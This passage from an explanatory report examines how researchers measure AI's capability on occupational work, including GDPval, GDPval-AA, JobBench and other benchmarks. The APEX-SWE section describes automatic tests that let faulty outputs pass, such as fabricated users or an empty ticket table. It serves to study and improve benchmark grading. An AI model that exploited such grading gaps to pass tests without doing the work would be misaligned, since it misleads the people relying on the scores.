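Here g(t) is the productivity gain from using AI, and μ(t) is the barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a confidentiality rule. The worker's own barrier, such as having to learn the tool, is ξ(i), and ε(i, t) covers whatever else varies. Exposure ratings estimate only the gain, so a task can have a high rating but little AI use if any of the barriers is large.

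The survey gives good evidence that barriers to using AI affect who uses it. Workers who do the same activity have roughly the same AI systems available, yet many use them and many don't. Experience seems to account for some of this difference. When a worker uses AI for 10 percentage points more of their other activities, the chance of using it for a given activity rises by about 5 to 7 percentage points. To separate the effect of experience from enthusiasm for AI, the researchers used differences in how common AI use is among other people who do the same activities. The estimate assumes that, within a broad occupational group, enthusiasts don't have activities better suited to AI. The researchers could not check this by comparing only workers in the same detailed occupation, because too little variation remained.

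These findings explain differences between people better than they explain low use across a whole occupation. If a privacy rule or a lack of skill can explain why any task goes unused, no record of use could count against an exposure rating. Anyone who attributes low use to a barrier needs separate evidence of it, such as a ban on uploading patient records, or a rise in use after an employer approves a tool. Some barriers also belong in the rating itself. For example, a cost estimate that needs a company's internal data is E2 under the 2023 rubric, so the rating predicts low use of an ordinary chatbot for it.

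Use doesn't prove capability, either. Handa and colleagues couldn't see what people did with Claude's answers, and some users may have thrown them away. Still, heavy and repeated use is stronger evidence that AI can help with a task than lack of use is evidence that it can't. For drug refills, the records don't show whether AI does the task badly or the law bars it from doing the task. To find out, someone has to give an AI system the task and check the result.

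## How GDPval turns occupations into a test

OpenAI tried to turn office occupations into a test with GDPval, a benchmark it released in September 2025. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, usually with background files, and a deliverable, the finished work a human expert supplied. An AI model gets the same request and makes its own version. A professional from the occupation compares the two without knowing which is which.

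In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of occupational tasks give earlier evidence than records of AI use, because new technologies often take years or decades to spread. They used O\*NET to choose the occupations and label the tasks, but working professionals wrote the tasks.

### Choosing the occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They ranged from real estate (13.8 percent) to information (5.4 percent) and together made up about 76 percent of GDP. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation and calculated its total pay, mostly by multiplying employment by average salary. From each sector, they took the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay.

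GDPval has 44 occupations and not 45 because retail trade supplied only four. Probably no fifth passed the digital test, since the fourth, private detectives and investigators, earned $2.4 billion in total, compared with $477 billion for general and operations managers, at the top of the retail list.

For the digital test, OpenAI's model GPT-4o labelled every O\*NET task of an occupation as 1 (digital) or 0 (manual). The researchers weighted each task by the average of its three O\*NET ratings, after dividing each rating by its maximum:

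w(i) = (R(i)/100 + I(i)/5 + F(i)/7) / 3

R is relevance, I is importance and F is frequency, coded from 1 to 7. An occupation passes if its digital tasks have at least 60 percent of the total weight.

Counter and rental clerks passed narrowly. GPT-4o labelled 10 of their 16 tasks as digital, for a score of 63.9 percent. Each of those ten tasks has at least 5.7 percent of the weight, so relabelling any one of them as manual would have dropped the occupation from the benchmark. Some of the labels look arbitrary. Advising customers on the care of merchandise counts as digital, while greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent counts as manual, though a clerk can do both at the same counter.

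The prompt probably caused this, because GPT-4o had to choose between "primarily manual/physical" and "primarily digital/knowledge work", and a conversation fits neither label well. The second label also covers knowledge work that needs no computer, which may be why registered nurses score 81 percent. Accountants and auditors score 100 percent, so GPT-4o must have labelled every task on their list as digital, apparently including the inventory check.

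The task weights make little difference. Each of the rental clerks' tasks has between 4.8 and 7.0 percent of the weight, compared with 6.25 percent under equal weighting. A task that workers do hourly gets a frequency code of 7 and one they do yearly gets a 1, although the hourly task may happen 2,000 times as often. OpenAI checked its digital scores against an older economic measure of job content and found that occupations with higher scores involved more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This supports the broad division between digital and non-digital occupations but doesn't settle borderline cases.

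### From an O\*NET entry to a finished task

OpenAI recruited professionals to supply the files, deadlines and standards that O\*NET's task statements lack. They had at least four years' experience in their occupations, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted about 10 percent of applicants, and most of the experts lived in the United States, Britain or Canada.

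The experts based their tasks on work they had done, then matched those tasks to task statements in their occupation's O\*NET entry. The statements therefore served to check that the tasks were varied, and no expert had to turn a statement such as "Prepare adjusting journal entries" into a test.

One public task comes from audio and video technicians. They earn $4.3 billion a year in total, the fourth-highest figure among the information sector's chosen occupations, and their digital score is 79 percent. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that tests AI models, reprints the full request. The technician works for a touring band and must draw a stage plot, a diagram showing a venue's crew where each performer, microphone and speaker goes.

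The request describes five musicians and their equipment. Both lead singers use earpieces but also want to hear themselves through floor speakers. The drummer also sings, without an earpiece, and wants a floor speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The deliverable is a one-page PDF with icons, labels and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

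Before a task entered the benchmark, OpenAI's models screened it for problems, such as work that seemed to take only five minutes. A generalist then checked it against the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it from the information given, and a third reviewer worked with the task's writer on revisions. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Most reviewers came from the same pool as the writers, so they may have shared the writers' views of what good work looks like.

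The review didn't remove every oddity. The stage plot request puts the drum kit "center down stage", close to the audience, which is unusual for a touring band. A technician might phone the band to check, but a model in this test has to follow the instruction or guess.

OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and kept the rest private. The experts estimated that the median public task took five hours and the longest took 100.

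### Comparing the deliverables

A grader can easily check that the stage plot shows five floor speakers and two earpiece feeds, but judging whether a stage crew could read the diagram at a glance is harder. OpenAI therefore had experts in the occupation compare a model's deliverable with the human one and choose the better, or call it a tie.

Each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about as many hours as a person works in a year. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes included its own name in its output.

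Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts. They scored each verdict as 1 if the model's deliverable won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, averaged over many comparisons. Agreement was 66 percent between the automated grader and the experts, and 71 percent among the experts themselves.

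A coin toss would score 50 percent on this measure, so even the experts were well short of consensus. Averaging many comparisons reduces this noise in a model's overall score, but a single verdict isn't very reliable. Agreement is also easier to reach when a model is weak. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human would have agreed with the experts on most of them. Agreement was lower for OpenAI's stronger models, where the automated grader would be most useful. This may be partly because models tend to favour their own output.

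### The results in 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6 percent of its deliverables judged as good as or better than the human expert's. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half" of tasks, and the conference version corrected it to "just under half".

A score of 50 percent on this win-or-tie measure would still fall short of parity. If two equally good experts tie in 20 percent of comparisons and each wins 40 percent, each has a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. The more often graders call a tie, the higher a model must score to match the human expert. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate for wins plus ties, so the two are easy to confuse.

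Claude did best on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 did best on following instructions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 45 to 48 percent of comparisons on PDFs, spreadsheets and slide decks, but only 14 percent on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22 percent. The tasks also come from different occupations, so file format may not fully explain these differences.

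Scores also depended on how OpenAI ran the model. GPT-5's win rate rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Many of its earlier losses came from errors visible on the page, such as black squares in PDFs.

### Where scores stand now

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In OpenAI's updated figures from 2026, the best model won or tied against experts in roughly 74 percent of comparisons, above the 50 percent line.

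The most frequently updated results come from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' own version of the test. It uses the 220 public tasks and gives each model a computer environment, web access and up to 250 turns. An AI judge then compares one model's stage plot with another's and picks the better one. According to Artificial Analysis, each comparison's judge is drawn from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

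The results become Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other, with a tie counting as half a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.1 of the leaderboard with a rating of 1866. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 1856. By the rating formula, Claude would beat Kimi in 51 percent of comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

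Adding 500 to every rating would leave the gaps between them unchanged, so someone has to fix one rating, called the anchor, to set the scale. For version 2.1, Artificial Analysis set DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude's rating of 1866 therefore means that its work should beat DeepSeek's about 82 percent of the time. This figure is approximate because the calculation also allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker deliverable.

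The rating doesn't show how Claude compares with people. Claude would beat human experts' deliverables 89 percent of the time if they rated 1500 on this scale, and 45 percent of the time if they rated 1900. To measure this, Artificial Analysis would have to include human work in the comparisons and report that work's rating.

An earlier version did have a human reference point. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 for version 2 of the benchmark. In July it rated a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1559, which implies that the model would beat human experts about 96 percent of the time. It changed the scale in September, so ratings from the two scales can't be compared directly.

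The 96 percent also rests on a different kind of evidence from OpenAI's 74 percent. OpenAI's study compared each model's work directly with an expert's. An Elo rating can place a model far above humans mainly because it beat other models, and that placement is reliable only if the judges' preferences are consistent along the whole chain of comparisons. AI judges may also favor features of AI writing that human experts don't. A panel of three reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences but can't remove preferences that all three share.

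GDPval-AA is good for comparing models with one another. The expert comparisons are better evidence of whether models match people, although human graders have preferences too.

### The cost of checking the work

When GDPval came out, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could finish its tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That figure compares only the time taken to produce a deliverable, and leaves out the time someone must spend checking the model's work and redoing it if it isn't good enough.

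Patwardhan and colleagues worked out the time for an expert who tries the model once. Leaving out the few minutes the model needs, the formula is

expected time = c + (1 − p) · h

Here c is the time spent checking, p is the chance that the result is good enough, and h is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. Suppose h is 60 minutes. If checking takes 15 minutes and the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, the expected time is 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes and the model succeeds half the time, the expected time is 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 minutes, which is longer than doing the task alone.

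Using the model saves time only if c, the time it takes to check the output, is less than p · h, the model's success rate multiplied by the time a person needs to do the task. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on a one-hour task saves time if checking takes less than 48 minutes. At a 50 percent success rate, the limit is 30 minutes.

The public GDPval tasks took experts 404 minutes on average to complete and graders 109 minutes to assess. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39 percent of the time. If an expert tries GPT-5 first, reviews its output, and does the task themselves when the output falls short, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The table gives the speed-up for four OpenAI models.

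| Model | Win rate | Model's time alone | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is the fastest of the four, but using it takes more time than it saves, because an expert would spend 109 minutes checking work that usually fails. On these figures, a model saves time only if it succeeds more than about 28 percent of the time. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if checking still took that long. At a success rate of 74 percent, the expert would be about 1.8 times as fast.

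The formula is too strict because it treats every loss to the human expert as a failure. OpenAI had other experts re-examine a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic, and in another 23 percent of ratings they preferred the model's version. If those shares hold for all its losses, about 82 percent of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, and the speed-up rises from 1.12 to about 2.2. Checking might also take less than 109 minutes, since the graders had to assess and compare two deliverables.

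Other simplifications make the model look better than it is. The calculation uses one average success rate, but models won most often on tasks of under two hours. Suppose half the tasks take 120 minutes and the model succeeds on 55 percent of them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it succeeds on 23 percent. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39 percent, but the expected time rises to about 405 minutes, which eliminates the saving. The last column of the table also assumes every new attempt has the same chance of success, although a model that has misunderstood a request may well misunderstand it again.

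The formula also holds only if the expert catches every failure. In the one-hour example with 15 minutes of checking, suppose the expert misses a quarter of the failures, or 5 percent of all results, and each missed failure later takes ten hours to fix. The expected time rises from 27 minutes to 15 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 54 minutes, almost as long as doing the task by hand. The experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

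### What the choices exclude

Each choice in building GDPval excluded some kinds of work. The 5 percent rule left out construction, transport and private education. Choosing occupations by total pay favoured large ones, so interpreters and survey researchers are missing, though they ranked highest in the 2023 human exposure ratings. The test for digital work removed most manual jobs.

Within the 44 occupations, OpenAI excluded tasks that depend on personal data, specialized company software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. An accountant's test can therefore include an audit report but not the meeting with the client about it. Requests also contain nearly all the information needed for the task, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI removed some of it. Very short tasks are missing too (the shortest public one took half an hour), though models might do well on them.

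The public tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities, and OpenAI bases its claim to cover the majority of them on this count. An activity counts as covered if even one task involves it. Coverage of task statements is much lower, at 208 of the 1,470 for these occupations, or 14 percent. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so one unusual task can move the occupation's result by 20 percentage points.

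OpenAI's best-known figure for the benchmark's scope is the $3 trillion a year that people in the 44 occupations earn. It would be a mistake to multiply this by a win rate and conclude, for example, that AI could do $1.4 trillion of work in 2025, because the $3 trillion covers everything these people do, including the meetings, physical work and supervision that GDPval doesn't test. General and operations managers and registered nurses together earn more than a quarter of the total. But every occupation has five public tasks, so a film editor's task counts as much towards the overall score as a nurse's, though nurses as a group earn 134 times as much as film editors.

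Even when a model wins a comparison, using it doesn't save the expert's whole wage. In OpenAI's calculation for 2025, GPT-5 won 39 percent of comparisons, but trying it first reduced the expert's time by only 11 percent.

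## How much work other benchmarks cover and what they grade

GDPval's public tasks touch only 14 percent of the task statements for its 44 occupations, but few tests of AI agents are broader. Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, including GDPval, with the work Americans do and found that the benchmarks concentrate on a few kinds of work. Even when a benchmark includes a task, its grading may check only part of the result.

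### Where the 43 benchmarks concentrate

Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if the AI acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble real work. They used GPT-5 to assign each test task to every category that applied in two O\*NET lists, the 23 job families and the 41 generalized work activities.

The researchers sorted only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Large benchmarks tend to repeat similar tasks, so they added tasks from each benchmark five at a time and stopped once new ones brought in few new categories. WebShop, a simulated online shop with 12,251 tasks, contributed 300. A field's share of the sample therefore depends more on how many benchmarks address it than on how many tasks those benchmarks contain.

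In a sample of 90 tasks, GPT-5 and two human annotators agreed about 90 percent of the time. Disagreements mostly came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

Computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6 percent of US employment, has by far the largest share of benchmark tasks. Three other families involve mostly digital work but have very few tests.

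| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of mapped test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

These shares are out of 19,179 matches, so legal work has about 60. The total apparently counts a task more than once if it matches several families. Wang and colleagues see the three families as missed opportunities, but the 88 percent figure overstates the case for management. A language model labelled each O\*NET task as either digital or physical, a forced choice much like the one OpenAI used for GDPval, so motivating staff or settling a dispute probably counts as digital. Those conversations are much harder to turn into a test than a lawyer's contracts.

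The benchmarks give far more attention to the work activities "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" than to most others. Yet these activities account for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of US employment, weighted by their importance in each occupation, which is close to the 2.4 percent average across all 41 activities. Activities that involve other people receive very little attention, though most jobs include them. Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders choose tasks for convenience, favouring those with clear instructions and results that a program can check.

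### What a coverage percentage counts

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5 percent of the job-family taxonomy and 85.4 percent of the activity taxonomy. Coverage here is

coverage = categories with at least one matching task / all categories

Wang and colleagues define a category as a full path through the taxonomy, from the top level to the finest. For job families, that would mean going down to 743 occupations and their tasks, but the published figures are much coarser. The 56.5 percent equals 13 of 23 families, and the 85.4 percent equals 35 of 41 activities. The job-family figure for each individual benchmark is also a multiple of 1/23.

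One test task is enough to mark a whole occupational family as covered. A single task about drafting a contract would cover the legal family, which also includes judges and mediators. Nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, cover 5 of the 23 families.

GDPval covers 24 activities, more than any other benchmark, and 11 families, the same number as GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. OpenAI counted 26 activities in GDPval, so two separate mappings gave similar results. The activity figures for three other benchmarks are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the researchers counted broader groups of activities there and that those figures aren't comparable with the rest.

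Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, a newer count, shows how much the level of detail matters. It includes 29 public agent benchmarks on which models still have room to improve, and it counts an O\*NET task as covered once at least five test prompts involve it.

| Level | Covered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job families with a covered occupation | 16 | 22 | 73% |
| Occupations with a covered task | 208 | 923 | 23% |
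| Tasks | 924 | 18,797 | 5% |

The same 29 benchmarks cover most of the economy or very little of it, depending on the row of the table. Mercor makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing gaps, but anyone can repeat a count like this.

A benchmark can score an occupation while testing little of its work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark mapped to O\*NET, gives payroll clerks a score of 0.85 based on three test items that involve one of the job's six relevant intermediate activities. Statistical assistants score 0.93, also with one activity of six. The paper publishes these activity counts beside the scores, so readers can see how little of the job each score reflects.

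### Tasks that workers want to hand over

Benchmark builders who start from O\*NET must choose among its nearly 19,000 tasks. GDPval starts with the occupations that have the highest total earnings. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object in *JobBench* that this treats workers as labour to replace, and they start instead with the tasks workers want to hand over.

Their source is WORKBank, the database that Shao and colleagues built from their survey. It has ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations, collected between January and May 2025. Workers rated only tasks they knew. They first thought about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. Then they rated how much they would like AI to take over the task completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

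The average answer was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1 percent of tasks, but for only 17.1 percent in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. The full survey collected 7,016 ratings, or about eight at most for a typical task, so replacing a few respondents could move a task's average from one side of 3 to the other.

Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages and chose 35. Within each occupation, they kept duties that workers wanted to hand over and that a digital test could include and grade. Experts recruited through the online platforms Prolific and Upwork sketched tasks from these duties, and AI tools helped expand the sketches into requests, files and grading criteria. This produced 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set.

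Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source material. One of their tasks gives the agent federal guidance and several years of water-quality data, and the agent must find where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at risk and assemble material for a story. In GDPval's reporting task, by contrast, the sources are already gathered and the model must produce an edited article.

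### How JobBench scores an agent

Each JobBench task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, grouped into rubrics. An agent gets credit for a rubric only if it meets every criterion in it. The score for a task is

s = Σ w(r) · z(r) / Σ w(r)

where w(r) is the weight of rubric r, and z(r) is 1 if the agent met all its criteria and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has three rubrics with ten criteria each and weights of 5, 3 and 2. An agent that misses one criterion in each of the last two rubrics meets 28 of 30 criteria and scores 50 percent. This makes sense when one wrong figure ruins a conclusion, but it means that a score of 50 percent doesn't mean half the work was right.

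Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder set, with 45.9 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 42.7 percent. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19 percent. These models came out by April 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The software around the model also affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30.6 percent in an open-source alternative.

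Li and colleagues contrast these scores with those on GDPval, where GPT-5.4 won or tied 83 percent of comparisons, up from 74 percent in an earlier update. On JobBench, the same model scored 38.9 percent. JobBench tasks seem harder, since GPT-5.4 took 2.4 times as long on them, but the two percentages measure different things. GDPval compares a model's deliverable with a person's, while JobBench checks it against a list of requirements. The JobBench leaderboard includes no human professionals, who might also miss many of the criteria.

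The scores for single occupations are even less certain. On the JobBench (2026) leaderboard, the top system scored 58 percent for social science research assistants and 12 percent for technical sales representatives. The harder set has three tasks for research assistants and two for sales representatives.

To make sure that every JobBench task was feasible, Li and colleagues had several agents attempt each one and kept it only if their attempts together earned more than 90 percent of its rubrics. This filter removes faulty tasks, but also sound ones that no current AI can do, so the scores probably overstate how well agents handle everything workers want to hand over. An AI judge grades the results. Its scores were within 0.7 points of a stronger AI model's, but Li and colleagues don't report a similar comparison with human graders.

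The JobBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of enhancing workers instead of replacing them. But the WORKBank survey question is about AI doing the task "completely", and the agent works alone, with no one to ask for advice. JobBench therefore measures automation of tasks that workers would gladly give up. A separate WORKBank question covers collaboration, and in 47 of the 104 occupations workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, which JobBench doesn't test.

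A model that is good at doing a task may not be good at helping someone else do it. In *CentaurBench*, Nagaraj (2026) had each model do seven work tasks itself and also write advice for a weaker model doing the same tasks. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best alone was not the best adviser. On three, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the models. People might use advice differently than a weak model does, but these results are a reason to test assistance directly.

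### Tasks generated from O\*NET statements

GDPval and JobBench needed experts to write tasks, which is slow and expensive. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, had an AI model write tasks from O\*NET statements and used public chat records to choose the occupations.

The chats come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between versions of ChatGPT and people who received free access to them. The researchers removed duplicates, chats in other languages and chats unrelated to work, which left 789,768. For each one, a model summarized the user's request, search software found the three O\*NET tasks closest in meaning, and another model removed the poor matches.

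Outsiders can check this method, which they can't do with Anthropic's and OpenAI's private logs, but the matching is loose. Of the chats with any match, 62 percent kept all three tasks, so one request often counts as using AI for three tasks. The index also shows fairly heavy use in protective services, a family that includes police officers and firefighters, because it assigns translation requests there. The chats are also old, and many involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

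Somerstep and colleagues built their capability test from software tools that AI agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. They found 1,520 servers (programs that offer such tools) in a public directory but could connect to only 627. About a third of the tools they tried worked properly. They matched working tools to O\*NET tasks by meaning. The model Kimi K2.5 then combined three tasks and their tools into a workplace request, with an answer key listing the tool calls an agent should make.

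In one task for a human resources specialist, the agent must arrange a Python programming test for an employee. It has to find her record, check that she has enough leave to take the test, write a question, build a quiz and schedule it. Another version omits details such as dates, so the agent has to ask a simulated user for them.

The researchers produced almost 5,000 requests for nine occupations, compared with 1,320 tasks in GDPval. But the requests draw on only 130 O\*NET tasks, or 0.7 percent of the list, and many are different combinations of the same tasks.

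Kimi K2.5 made about 60 percent of the required tool calls correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.08 for following the intended steps and 3.7 for basing its statements on what the tools returned. When a simulated user guided it, it followed the steps better but made more tool-call errors and unsupported statements. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the agent usually gets the overall procedure right but often gets details wrong.

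The main problem is that Kimi K2.5 wrote the requests and the answer keys, played the user, simulated the tools' responses and was the model under test. It may misunderstand a request in the same way when writing it and when answering it. Its simulated tools may also tolerate more errors than real ones. The grading can also be too strict. An agent gets no credit for a required call if it never uses the tool named in the answer key, even if it reaches the same result another way. The tests don't require agents to produce documents or spreadsheets, because few of the tools could edit files.

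Somerstep and colleagues also report that capability is ahead of adoption. They count a task as adopted if it appears at least four times in the old chats, but they measure capability with a 2026 model, so part of the gap may just reflect the chats being older than the model.

### Choosing tasks by pay, wishes or use

| | GDPval | JobBench | Open Source Economic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for choosing occupations | Total pay | Workers' wishes, then total pay | Recorded chatbot use and available tools |
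| Occupations | 44 | 35 | 9 |
| Writer of the tasks | Professionals | Recruited experts with AI help | An AI model |
| Main grading method | Experts compare AI work with human work | An AI judge applies rubrics | An AI judge checks tool calls and steps |

Pay is a sensible basis for estimating how much money AI could affect. But it is little help in identifying which parts of a well-paid job are suitable for AI, and it gives large occupations more weight.

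Knowing which duties workers would gladly lose is useful for deciding what to build. It is a poor basis for predicting job losses, because employers usually decide which jobs to cut. A benchmark based on workers' wishes leaves out work that employers might automate against workers' will.

Recorded use shows where people already try AI, so tests based on it are likely to matter to today's users. But it favours tasks that AI could already help with at the time, and it misses work where employers ban chatbots or where nobody has thought of using one. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of Claude use in early 2025. They take this as a sign of unmet demand, which is plausible, but an occupation's share of use also depends on how many people work in it.

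JobBench also ranked its occupations by pay, so the three methods overlap. All three also require work that an AI can do on a computer and that someone can grade, which excludes tasks such as an accountant's meeting with a client. This requirement probably shapes the benchmarks as much as the choice between pay, wishes and use.

### Four things to report about a benchmark

Coverage figures are based on what a task asks for, so they don't show how much of the answer anyone checks. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) propose in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that benchmark builders report four things separately.

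- The represented activity is the kind of work that the task stands for, such as analysis or record-keeping.
- The tested setting covers the files and tools available, the role the AI plays, and the point in the workflow where it starts and stops.
- The required work product is what the next person or system needs to receive, including any sources they need to check it.
- The evaluated result is the part of that product that the grading checks.

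Suppose a benchmark asks for adjusting journal entries. The activity is record-keeping, the setting might be a spreadsheet ledger with supporting invoices, and the required product is a set of entries whose amounts match the invoices. If the automatic test only checks that debits equal credits, an entry that records a $500 invoice as $5,000 on both sides will pass.

Hua and colleagues wanted a unit of activity broader than a task and narrower than an occupation. O\*NET's own levels didn't suit them, so they used software to group its task statements by meaning, then revised the groups by hand and arrived at 18 activities. They excluded occupations that need little preparation, as well as mainly physical tasks and routine clerical ones. Of two reviewers who saw only example tasks, one recognized 15 of the 18 activities and the other recognized 16. The hardest boundary to draw was between record-keeping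 and carrying out a procedure, which matters because their main example involves both.

### What the APEX-SWE tests let through

One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from Mercor, is to write a script that uploads a CSV file of user records to a dated folder in a simulated cloud storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none of them compares the uploaded records with the original file.

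Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts that passed all six tests. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. When they added a single check that compared the uploaded rows with the original, the three scripts failed and the official solution still passed. The benchmark also has a written rubric that mentions reading the file, but a model's pass or fail depends only on the automatic tests.

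They then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the benchmark's Integration category, which involves connecting different services, and checked whether each task's tests compare the deliverable with the data that should determine its contents.

| Checking against the source data | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Everything the source determines | 12 |
| Some of it | 10 |
| None of it | 3 |

In 13 of the 25 tasks, a deliverable could contain altered source data and still pass every test. One task was to write a script that archived support tickets and reported how quickly staff had resolved them. A script that never contacted the ticket system, uploaded a table with only headings and reported zero tickets passed all 14 tests.

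Hua and colleagues confirmed the problem in two of the 13 tasks by running faulty scripts, and judged the other 11 from the test code. Their judgements seem fairly reliable. A second person independently rated all 25 tasks and agreed on 21. After the researchers clarified their definitions, a third person agreed on all 25, but this was an easier test because the clarifications were based on the same tasks.

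Incomplete checks occur mostly in tasks that produce lists. Eleven of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks produce many records, while ten of the 12 with full checks produce a single record or value. Testing for one expected number is easy, but comparing a whole table takes more work. Much office work produces tables, so tests for accountants or payroll clerks could easily have the same weakness.

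The audit doesn't show that AI models exploit these gaps. A model that uploads the right file also passes, and perhaps most passing solutions are correct. To find out how inflated the scores are, someone would have to run the stricter checks on the models' actual answers. The audit also leaves out the benchmark's other category, in which models diagnose system failures.

### Telling a grading gap from a limit of scope

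No test can check everything that matters at work, so an unchecked requirement isn't always a fault. Hua and colleagues judge each one by its source. If the task's own materials or the benchmark's stated claims include the requirement but the grading doesn't check it, it is an evaluation gap, and the builders should add a check or narrow their claims. If the requirement comes only from an analyst's knowledge of how the work normally proceeds, it marks a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the builders claimed, but it doesn't support wider conclusions.

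The upload task tells the model to upload that particular file, so the missing comparison is a gap. OfficeQA Pro, a test that uses old US Treasury bulletins, has a gap for a different reason. One question asks for an inflation-adjusted comparison of defence spending, and the grading checks only the final number. The builders say the benchmark measures reasoning grounded in documents, but a model that remembered or guessed the number would get full marks.

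One public GDPval task shows both a limit of scope and a gap. It asks for a tool to assess the risk of applicants for federal grants. A real office would also need a signature and an archived record, but neither the task nor OpenAI's description of the benchmark mentions them, so Hua and colleagues treat their absence as a limit of scope. The task does require the tool to work for all types of applicant, but the public grading rubric doesn't check this, which makes it a gap. Experts who compare whole deliverables could still notice if a tool didn't meet this requirement, so the gap affects rubric-based scores more than OpenAI's main results.

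The rule makes grading disputes easier to settle because critics have to point to a sentence in the task or in the builders' claims. But broad claims are open to interpretation. For example, OpenAI describes GDPval's tasks as realistic, economically valuable work, and a grant manager could reasonably argue that a realistic risk assessment includes the sign-off. Under the rule, builders can also avoid gaps by claiming less, but this helps only if the people who quote the scores repeat the narrower claim.

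Hua and colleagues deliberately leave out the reliability of grading, such as how often graders agree and how many tasks a score is based on. So a benchmark can check every requirement and still have noisy scores, as GDPval does when its expert graders disagree.

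## Tasks that depend on one another

Exposure scores and most benchmarks treat an occupation's tasks as separate items, and researchers add up the ratings or average the test results. In an accountant's work, though, each task depends on earlier ones. The adjusting entries go into accounts that someone has already set up, the inventory check tests those entries, and the audit report relies on all of this work.

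Adding up separate task scores can overstate how useful AI is, because a mistake in one task can spoil the others. It can also understate it, because a firm may save more by handing over several neighbouring tasks to AI together than by handing over each one alone.

### Two calculations for the accountant

Suppose an AI system does each of the accountant's five tasks correctly 90 percent of the time, and the client can use the result only if all five are right. If errors in different tasks are independent, the chance of that is

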